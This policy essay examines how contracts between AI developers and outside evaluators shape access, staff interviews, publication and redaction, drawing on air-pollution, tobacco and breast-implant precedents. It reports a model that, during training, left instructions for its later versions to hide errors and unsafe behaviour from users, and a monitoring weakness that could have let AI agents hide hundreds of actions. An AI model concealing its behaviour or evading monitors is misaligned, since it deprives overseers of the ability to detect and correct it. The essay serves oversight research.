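An arbiter that takes no money from a developer and was appointed by someone else may still need the developer's permission to see anything. The contract that grants this permission sets the question the arbiter will answer, the records it may see, the people it may talk to, how long it has and how much it may publish. A developer that writes these terms can use them to get a mild report from an honest arbiter without asking for one.

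In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised terms that would make this harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its actual terms on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November.

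### The question asked

OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different question. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the rules and safeguards that keep them under human control. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims it will test, which are in substance:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while in use inside OpenAI.
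- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

OpenAI has reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model, during training, began leaving instructions for its later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may investigate only the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to. If it found no attempt at concealment by one model between January and March, OpenAI could quote that finding accurately while launching a different model in May, and many readers would assume the finding covered the new model. Apollo will list the questions it could not assess, which should help careful readers.

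METR has more freedom to direct its work. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run and can change its experiments as it learns more. OpenAI chose the run, but the largest is an obvious choice, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI picked it for convenience. A second METR assessment would test whether OpenAI's monitoring systems detect such misbehaviour. Its scope was still under discussion in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

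Besides looking for gaps in OpenAI's own safety tests, Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results when deciding whether a model is ready for release. The later study could be more valuable, because good tests protect nobody if the company releases a model that fails them. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

### Systems and records

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only put questions to the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect all the model's internal workings and retrain it. The paper argues that evaluators with deeper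 access miss fewer dangers, and that they raise fewer false alarms because they can rerun a suspicious test and find out what produced the result.

Even complete access to a finished model leaves some questions open. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, an outsider would need the training data and logs to find out whether the developer trained it to pass that particular test.

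Anthropic has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

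Apollo's access at OpenAI is narrower, covering only material that bears on subversion, though Apollo can also query intermediate versions of the models. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

That promise is worth having, but Apollo would find it hard to enforce. Evidence that a developer cut corners in training will nearly always reveal something about how it trains its models, so OpenAI could honestly call the evidence confidential. Apollo would then have to prove OpenAI's motive for doing so. A list of closed subjects is easier to enforce, since an outsider can at least argue about whether a document falls under one of them.

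### Talking to staff

In its pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Interviews can lead an arbiter to records it did not know to request. "They tell you what you're missing," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

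Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At OpenAI, Apollo may talk only to employees the company has authorised. Apollo can suggest names, but if any other employee approaches it, it must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

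Apollo also agreed to publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Such a rule makes some sense because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of a story, while a formal attestation puts the company on record, so a false one would be embarrassing later. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if no document supports it. Apollo presumably also has to tell OpenAI what it heard when it requests an attestation. If only three people could have known it, OpenAI may be able to work out who talked.

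### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees had a recent reason to worry about that. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators.

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property,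 which he denied. Wang did not link her dismissal to an evaluator. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email, and that she had earlier had access to it for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company also said that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside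 evaluator. METR declined to comment.

An outsider cannot decide between these accounts, because a person whose job is to talk to investigators can still share something he should have kept confidential, and a company can still use a minor breach as a pretext. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI did not say what the further breach was or whether it had told the three researchers about it. He also accepts that an employer may have good legal and ethical reasons for silence.

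The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is second-hand testimony from a party to the dispute, but employees who don't know why a colleague was fired will probably be cautious. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

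OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but in November it announced METR as one of its four assessors. The list of authorised employees sets clear but tight limits for Apollo's potential informants. Korbak wrote that OpenAI was quietly walking back Altman's promise, and that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access instead of a specific job.

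### Why informants matter to independence

A developer that cannot punish an arbiter may still be able to punish the people the arbiter relies on. Suppose ten employees know about a fault that appears in no document. If each has a 10% chance of mentioning it in a private interview, the chance that the arbiter hears of it from at least one of them is 65%. If they think their managers will find out, and the chance for each falls to 2%, the arbiter's chance falls to 18%. If they are unafraid but the arbiter may speak to only three of them, it is 27%. (The sums assume that each employee decides separately. If one dismissal scares all of them at once, the arbiter may hear nothing.)

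Informants also keep the arbiter honest, because employees who told it about a fault are best placed to reveal that it hid the fault. If they're too frightened to contradict its published report, a dishonest arbiter is less likely to be exposed. Protecting informants therefore makes the arbiter more likely both to find a fault and to report it.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluations. The letter calls for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. A contract could provide that protection by letting evaluators interview any willing employee without a manager present and withhold interviewees' names. It would also have to forbid the developer from punishing employees for what they said.

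### Time

Developers have often given evaluators only days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Hugging Face investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have written their report without those transcripts.

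METR and Redwood Research did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August with one researcher each, or about six person-weeks in total. Apollo's pilot is much larger, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, or about 100 person-weeks.

Delayed publication can matter as much as a short visit. METR and Redwood published their summary of that review on 22 October, ten weeks after they finished it. They had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A delay is reasonable while a company repairs a weakness that others could exploit. But if the weakness bears on whether a model is safe to release, and the company releases the model in the meantime, the public learns of it too late.

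### The right to publish

Companies can promise editorial independence and still disagree with evaluators about what it means. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

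OpenAI's denial and the anonymous accounts can both be accurate. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside the company, the company has something close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes, even if it doesn't approve the text beforehand. An evaluator's editorial independence therefore depends on how the contract defines "confidential."

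On 14 October METR published its own conditions in a post called *Our approach to working with AI companies*. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. Anthropic announced its system of access the next day. It has three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
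- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier, where access is close to an employee's and publication rights are similar to those in the second.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without asking first. Anthropic can require redactions only within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. These terms meet METR's request for openness about redactions. Its request for private interviews is less clearly settled, because encouraging employees to speak freely does not guarantee that nobody will ask them afterwards what they said.

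The first tier gives Anthropic the veto it gave up over METR. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a working relationship. It will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. That is a natural way to develop trust, but SecureBio knows that Anthropic will read its review shortly before deciding whether to promote it. An evaluator's first review would better test its independence if the company had to set the conditions for promotion beforehand and could not count an unfavourable verdict against the evaluator.

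The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two arrangements at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Most internal tools, apart from a few closed categories | Material on subversion, for agreed models and periods | Internal code and documentation |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Authorised employees only | Some technical staff |
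| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports with independent conclusions | A broad summary of a 61-page private report |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions | Sensitive information |
| May the evaluator discuss redactions? | Yes, and dispute them | Yes, and explain their effect on the conclusions | Not independently |

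OpenAI's terms for Apollo fall short of Anthropic's terms for METR on records and staff. As Von Arx and Mowshowitz both argue, OpenAI's terms also fall short of what Altman promised in September, because an employee would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

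OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Apollo accepted the terms as an ambitious first step, though it believes a fully independent assessment requires the access an employee has. Mowshowitz also welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. OpenAI has improved noticeably on redactions since the summer, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed.

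### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reason to withhold information that would help someone cause harm. An evaluator's report on how to get past a safeguard can serve as instructions for doing so. But this reason often no longer applies once the company has repaired the weakness, because attackers can't use it anymore. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it had in use. METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs, so the public has only OpenAI's word that they worked.

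Trade secrets protect the company more than the public, but evaluators cannot ignore them while participation is voluntary, because a developer that expects an evaluator to leak its methods will probably not invite one. METR and Redwood said the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report.

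Someone who thinks the AI race is already too fast should take seriously Anthropic's worry about helping other developers speed up, but it is also a convenient argument for a company that wants to stay ahead. One test is whether the company will show the details to someone with no competitive use for them, such as a government scientist. If rivals are its only worry, it should have little reason to refuse.

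These reasons do little to justify withholding material from the arbiter itself, which a company would have to fear might leak or misuse it. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely but possible, for example if someone who reviews several companies unintentionally carries knowledge from one to another. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

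Observers would make private interviews almost impossible. Exclusivity is less harmful, but an evaluator with few staff could serve fewer developers and would then depend more on each. METR offers a milder alternative, which is to limit what its own staff share with each other. Its team at Anthropic does not share that work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. For tests of unreleased models, METR uses animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers involved can see the models' output. METR also tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers. That reassures the companies, but it means someone at METR who disagreed with a softened report could say very little about it.

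### How readers can check a redacted report

Readers need to know that material is missing from a report before they can ask what it was. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports, of which 30 contain evidence that damages the developer's claim. The developer removes that evidence from 15 of them, and removes harmless trade secrets from 14 of the other 70. If the redactions are unmarked, 85 reports appear to contain no damaging evidence, but 15 of those originally did. If evaluators mark every redaction, readers can rely on the 56 reports that show neither damaging evidence nor redactions. Each of the other 29 has a roughly even chance of having had damaging evidence removed. Readers could tell these 29 apart if evaluators could also state whether the missing material counted against the developer.

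Contracts should therefore always give evaluators the right to comment on redactions. The developer can still keep its secrets, but it can't present an incomplete report as complete. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions comes close to this.

Fixing the redaction categories in advance helps because the company has to choose them before it knows what the evaluator will find. The categories also have to be narrow enough to leave useful evidence in the report. Anthropic described its categories as narrow, but its redactions still removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's November report. A contract could require the company to replace a secret number with a range where possible. If a company promised to act once AI had doubled the speed of its research, and the true speedup was 3.1 times, readers would only need to know that it was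 above 2.

An evaluator can also publish a log that describes each removed item without revealing it. In American lawsuits, a party that withholds a privileged document has to describe it well enough for the other side to contest the claim of privilege. In an online discussion, Lucas Sato of METR gave a short list of this kind for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025. He listed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said none of this had affected METR's conclusions. The list would be more useful in the report itself, with the reason for each removal.

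The categories and the log still rely on the developer and evaluator to describe the gaps fairly. A neutral reviewer could read the removed passages and decide whether each one fits the agreed categories, which evaluators do not always do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used its models, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

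The reviewer would not have to assess the model, so a retired judge with a technical adviser might do the work. Both sides would need to agree on the reviewer before the evaluation began, and the contract would need a short deadline for deciding appeals so that they could not hold up publication. The company would have to trust one more outsider with its secrets. Secrets that matter only to competitors lose their value with time, so the reviewer could set a date, perhaps a year later, on which the evaluator may restore each removed passage unless the company shows that the passage is still dangerous.

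## How both sides of a technical dispute are heard

An arbiter with full access and the right to publish can still reach a lopsided verdict if it hears only one side. Whoever words the question can omit awkward issues, and the party holding the data can choose what to share. If critics see the work only after publication, the arbiter has already committed to a verdict and has less reason to correct its mistakes. Rules of procedure can prevent some of this, and disputes over air pollution, tobacco and breast implants tested such rules long before disputes over AI.

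### Reopening the air pollution studies

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in 1980 to study the effects of vehicle emissions. When HEI published its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* in 2000, about half its money came from the EPA and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines. The EPA sets limits that the companies pay to meet, so the two funders often have opposing interests in HEI's findings.

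The reanalysis covered two studies that linked death rates to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. Harvard's Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a difference of 17%. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results to set new national limits on fine particles.

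Industry and members of Congress challenged the studies. Some critics thought the researchers had not properly allowed for smoking or lack of exercise. Others doubted that a few years of air measurements could represent decades of exposure. Nobody outside could test these objections without the raw data, and some people insisted that data gathered with federal money should be public. But the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. In April 1997 a Harvard dean offered a way out by asking HEI to organise an independent reanalysis, and the American Cancer Society later made the same request. HEI then went through these steps:

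1. In June 1997 its board appointed nine experts to supervise the work. The board ruled out anyone who had been involved in the two studies, but not everyone who had spoken publicly about the proposed limits. One of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar, had already published criticism of the evidence on particles.
2. The same month, 75 people, including the original researchers and their critics, met to discuss which questions a reanalysis should answer. An advisory board, with members from the EPA, Mobil and the United Auto Workers union among others, later commented on the plan.
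3. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The experts checked the best of them for close ties to the original researchers, for a part in writing the EPA's scientific review, and for research meant to promote a position on the limits. In November HEI chose a Canadian team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
4. In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement about the data. The original researchers remained the owners. Krewski's team could use the confidential records under secure conditions, and the original researchers would get all copies back or agree how to dispose of them.
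5. In April HEI presented the plan of analysis for public comment.
6. A separate panel reviewed the results. When HEI published them in July 2000, it printed the panel's commentary and the original researchers' comments in the same volume.

The public plan protected both sides from selective reporting. Suppose a sound study has a 5% chance of failing any one recheck by bad luck. Someone who quietly runs twenty independent rechecks has a 64% chance of finding at least one failure to publicise. Someone defending a weak study can likewise publish only the rechecks it passes. HEI still allowed changes to the plan during the work, after discussion with the supervising experts.

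Krewski's team audited a sample of the records, found a few errors that made no real difference, and repeated the original calculations. In the Six Cities data, the risk of death in the most polluted city was 1.28 times the risk in the least polluted, compared with 1.26 in the original analysis. For the Cancer Society study, the ratio was 1.18, compared with 1.17 originally. Adding factors such as marital status and physical activity changed little. But the link between particles and deaths weakened when the team allowed for sulfur dioxide, for similarities between neighbouring cities or, in the Six Cities data, for the fall in pollution over the years. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

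This finding was convenient for vehicle makers, who helped to fund HEI, because sulfur dioxide in the United States came mostly from power plants. Readers could see that the EPA also funded HEI and that the original researchers had been free to object in print. If they had known only about the vehicle makers' funding, they might have dismissed the finding.

The reanalysis shifted the dispute to questions of interpretation, which repeating the original calculations cannot settle. Lepeule (2012), in *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality*, recounts that Moolgavkar raised further objections in 2005 and 2007, even though he had sat on the supervising panel. He questioned whether the statistical models handled other risk factors properly and whether the risk rose in a straight line with pollution, and he pointed out that there were few measurements near or below the current limits.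 Politicians were also dissatisfied, and in August 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the EPA for the data behind both studies.

Krewski and his colleague Richard Burnett later worked with some of the researchers whose work they had checked. Pope, Burnett and colleagues followed the Cancer Society's participants for longer, and HEI published a further analysis in 2009. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reports that the analysis suggested deaths from heart disease might be much higher than previously thought. The collaboration suggests that the checkers were convinced, but it also means that their later joint work was not another independent check.

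Funding for the main air pollution programme of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) has become less balanced, although *HEI Sponsors* still says the institute typically receives "balanced funding". EPA grants for the programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while general industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million, according to HEI's *Annual Report 2025*. Industry's share of the two sums combined therefore rose from 55% to 70%. Separate EPA contracts for energy research more than doubled, so the agency still provided just over half of HEI's total revenue. In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI a new grant of $15 million over five years, according to the grants database HigherGov.

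Equal funding also protects HEI only while its funders disagree. If a government wants looser limits as much as the carmakers do, HEI can no longer count on one funder to defend it against the other.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

American tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, in the early 1950s. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*, they did so on the advice of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which told them to call for more research instead of denying the link between smoking and cancer. The committee then looked for other causes of cancer.

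The Council had a scientific advisory board of outside experts, but the companies' lawyers bypassed it. Internal documents described in the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) showed that the lawyers made "special project" grants to scores of scientists and research organisations during the 1970s and 1980s. They favoured research that might help the industry in court. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined the lawyers' part in choosing projects, using a wider collection of papers, some from an anonymous source. One company's general counsel called the Council the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy", according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, a page on a wiki run by campaigners.

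HEI and the Council both had outside scientists, so a board of experts is not enough. The Council's funders all wanted the same answer, so none had a reason to complain when the lawyers bypassed the board. At HEI, critics and the original researchers discussed the questions before anyone knew the answers, whereas the tobacco companies steered their committee towards other causes of cancer from the start. A board member could judge every application fairly and still spend years approving good studies that never tested whether cigarettes cause cancer. A drug company gains a similar advantage when it tests its drug against a weak rival. The Council also gave its opponents nothing like the right of reply that the original researchers had at HEI.

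The Council never had to deliver a verdict, and this helped the companies that funded it. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisers concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, but the Council kept paying for research for more than three decades, which let the companies keep calling the question open. The Council closed in 1998 as part of the companies' legal settlements with American states. Its history is a reason to ask whether a sponsor with an advisory board can spend money on the same subject without the board's approval.

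### A court's panel on breast implants

In the 1990s thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, saying the silicone had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. These lawsuits were about silicone gel itself, unlike the PIP case in Europe, which was about a fraudulent filling. By October 1999 courts had transferred more than 27,000 of the cases to one federal judge, Sam Pointer of Alabama. The manufacturers cited studies that found the implants safe. The women's experts replied that those studies could detect only the classic symptoms of known diseases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1996).

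*Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), a study for the federal courts' research centre, describes how Pointer had neutral scientists assess the evidence. The parties' attitudes to the idea depended more on tactics than on principle. A manufacturer suggested a neutral panel in 1994, and Pointer declined. In 1996 the women's lawyers asked for one because they feared that a series of local panels would stretch their resources, and the manufacturers objected.

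Pointer appointed six people to find four scientists, one each from toxicology, immunology, epidemiology and rheumatology. The selectors sold their shares in the companies and, over six months, spoke to hundreds of scientists. They wanted active researchers who had never studied implants or taken a public position on them. This made the panel look more neutral than HEI's, which included a known critic, but the members had more to learn. One member knew the research on breast cancer but had not reviewed the studies of the implants' alleged effects.

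The selectors also made candidates sign a statement that they had no conflicts of interest. One man who had reported none on the telephone then revealed that he had testified for a manufacturer six months earlier, for a fee of at least $10,000, and declined to sign.

After consulting both sides, Pointer asked the panel whether published research gave a scientific basis for concluding that implants caused certain diseases. He also asked whether reasonable scientists might disagree with the panel's answer. The parties submitted more than 35 feet of documents, and their experts appeared before the panel. A defence lawyer thought these experts had been more candid with their peers than they would have been with opposing lawyers.

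In November 1998 the panel reported that the evidence "has so far failed to show that silicone breast implants cause disease", as quoted in California Healthline's *SILICONE IMPLANTS*. The panel's epidemiologist had found no association between the implants and any of the connective tissue diseases, separately or combined.

The lawyers then cross-examined the panel. In February 1999 each side had three hours with each member and had to submit its questions in advance. In April the members testified on video for eight days so that courts around the country could use the recordings. The women's lawyers also demanded the members' notes, including those written in the margins of articles. Pointer ruled that the members were witnesses and had no general right to keep their work private, though he rejected some requests as useless. Some of the scientists were indignant, and one complained that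 "science was not served by this adversarial proceeding."

But the questioning also led the lawyers to a conflict of interest. One member had raised money from manufacturers for a professional conference unrelated to implants. The member had told the selectors about $5,000 from one company but not about $500 from another. The member had further contacts with the second company, including a half-day conference that the member was paid $750 to attend, and one of the company's foreign subsidiaries was paying for work by a statistician who helped the member. Under the conflict form, members were to report any changes to the selectors, who had disbanded by then.

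The women's lawyers asked Pointer to remove this member and withdraw the whole report. He refused, finding that the contacts had not affected the member's work. He had deliberately allowed panel members to deal with the companies on other matters, because he thought a stricter rule would have excluded many of the best-qualified academics. But he let the lawyers question the member at length about the payments, because there was at least an arguable appearance of bias. The sums were small, and the other three members had reached similar conclusions in their own fields, so the conflict is a poor reason to doubt the finding. It still brought the panel damaging publicity that a working channel for reporting new conflicts might have prevented.

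The report changed the litigation before any jury saw the recordings. Pointer said claims for immune and connective tissue disease dropped out of settlement talks, which lowered the amounts. Other judges cited the report when they excluded the women's experts. One judge refused to let a jury hear the panel's findings. The jury awarded $10 million, but the judge later overturned the award because no reliable science supported it.

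Most of the women's lawyers thought the procedure had failed to resolve the scientific questions, while the manufacturers' lawyers welcomed it. Yet nearly all the lawyers on both sides considered the February questioning fair, which suggests that a losing side will accept a procedure more readily than its result.

A British expert group had reached a similar conclusion in 1998, as did the American Institute of Medicine in 1999. This agreement is the best evidence that the panel was right, although all three groups relied on much the same published research. A fixed question makes it possible for a panel to reach an answer, but the answer applies only to that question. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, a disease outside the dispute Pointer's panel had examined.

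The panel took over three years and cost about $940,000, most of it public money, and the parties paid nearly $1.2 million more for lawyers to represent its members. In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones put similar questions to four advisers and had their reports about four months later, for roughly $76,000. He too concluded that the evidence against implants was unreliable, although his epidemiologist was less critical of the women's experts than the other three advisers were. Jones had also asked his own first cousin, a medical professor, to find the advisers. No lawyer complained to him, but the choice would have been easy to attack. The larger sum in Alabama paid for recorded testimony that courts nationwide could use and for the questioning that exposed the payments.

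### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, first proposed a permanent institution for technical disputes in 1967, and a presidential advisory group later asked him and two other scientists to work out the details. *The Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1976) describes a plan in which expert advocates for each side would argue in public before a panel of scientist-judges, while a neutral referee enforced the rules. The judges would be experts in neighbouring fields, so that none had a stake in the disputed research. Each side would state its factual claims and could challenge the other's. The judges would then list the facts both sides accepted, rule on the disputed claims where they could, and suggest research to settle the rest, but they would not give advice on policy.

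When Physics Today (1976) covered the plan in May, the task force had not decided whether arguments would be written or oral and had no dispute for a trial run. In 1977 the governor of Minnesota proposed a science court for a high-voltage power line that local farmers were fighting. The two sides could not agree on the court's terms, including whether it should consider the need for the line as well as the line's effects on health, and the court never sat.

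The closest thing to a trial came in 1980, when the FDA convened a public board of three scientists to consider the sweetener aspartame. The manufacturer, the agency's staff and outside critics presented their cases. The board rejected the claim that aspartame would cause brain damage, but wanted more research on brain tumours in rats before approval. The head of the FDA overruled the board the next year and approved the sweetener. He and the board disagreed both about what the studies had found and about how much doubt to accept before people started eating the product.

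Critics of the science court, including the physicist Barry Casper, objected that facts and values cannot be separated neatly. Suppose, for example, that an AI model raises a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 4% to 6%. One advocate can call this a 50% increase and the other an increase of two percentage points. Both are right, but no measurement can determine whether the increase amounts to "serious help".

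Kantrowitz could answer that the judges need only confirm the 4% and 6% figures. That would be useful, since parties often dispute the figures too. But someone still has to choose which facts the judges examine. In Minnesota, a court confined to health effects would have left out the farmers' question about whether anyone needed the power line.

The other objection is that a court gives both sides equal standing. If 97 of 100 specialists accept a claim and three reject it, a hearing with one advocate for each side makes opinion look evenly divided. The tobacco companies wanted the public to have that impression. A good verdict could correct it, but only after people had watched the hearing. Pointer's question about whether reasonable scientists might disagree is a partial remedy, because the arbiter has to report how contested the matter is. HEI's procedure gave critics a seat and a chance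 to comment without giving them equal standing.

Even when both sides get equal time, a company can pay for months of preparation, while its critics may have to rely on volunteers. A science court would therefore need to pay for the poorer side's experts, or its hearings would favour the side that could afford the better case.

### What these procedures need from an AI dispute

| Procedure | Who paid | Who could examine the data | Who set the question | Who could object before the verdict |
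|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEI reanalysis | Government and industry | A new team, in confidence | HEI's experts, after public discussion | Critics and the original researchers |
| Council for Tobacco Research | Tobacco companies | No outside check of the kind HEI arranged | The companies and their lawyers | No formal opponent |
| Breast implant panel | The courts and both parties | Everyone, for published research | The judge, after consulting both parties | Both parties, who cross-examined the panel afterwards |
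| Science court, as proposed | It never had a permanent budget | Both sides' advocates and the public | The two sides, under a referee | Both sides' advocates |

In a dispute about an AI model, the developer usually holds the data. An evaluator may see much of it, but critics generally cannot check the evaluator's interpretation. HEI's agreement on confidential records is a usable precedent. After an incident, a developer could keep ownership of its logs and let a second team, chosen with the critics' help, analyze them in a secure facility. For a disputed test, the developer would also have to preserve the exact version of the model and its settings. Harvard offered its records when Congress, industry and the EPA were all pressing for access, and a developer under less pressure could refuse.

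In many AI disputes, the two sides also haven't agreed on one question. Anthropic and METR both measured how much faster AI research had become, but against different baselines. The four claims Apollo is to test at OpenAI are better defined, because each could turn out to be false. A fuller agreement would name the model version, the test and the result that counts as failure, and both sides would sign it before the test.

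It would also specify who wins if the evidence is unclear. Suppose the parties agree that a model is unsafe if it raises beginners' success at a task by 10 percentage points or more. In a trial, 20 of 100 people succeed without the model and 26 of 100 succeed with it. The best estimate is a rise of 6 points, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 18. On these data, the developer wins if critics have to prove danger but loses if it has to prove safety. In the implant cases the women had to prove their claims, so a finding that the evidence had "failed to show" harm was enough to defeat them, but the same finding about an AI model would be much less reassuring.

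These procedures can also be too slow. The HEI reanalysis took three years from Harvard's request to publication, and in that time a developer would have replaced the disputed model several times. Even the four months the Oregon advisers took could be too long for a verdict on one model to matter. Slow procedures are better suited to claims that still apply when the model changes, such as claims that a company's monitoring works or that its tests predict behaviour in real use.

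The hardest part may be finding an opponent. The car industry and the implant makers had money and a strong reason to look for every weakness in the case against them. When a developer claims its model is safe, the only opponents may be scattered researchers and campaigners, none of whom can speak for the others or accept a result on their behalf. A rival developer would have the skill, but would also stand to gain from learning the company's secrets or embarrassing it. An alternative is to pay a small team to argue against the claim, with the same access as the arbiter and the right to publish its objections next to the verdict. The developer could choose a weak team, so the body that appoints the arbiter should appoint this team too.

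## Arbiters that answer to a government

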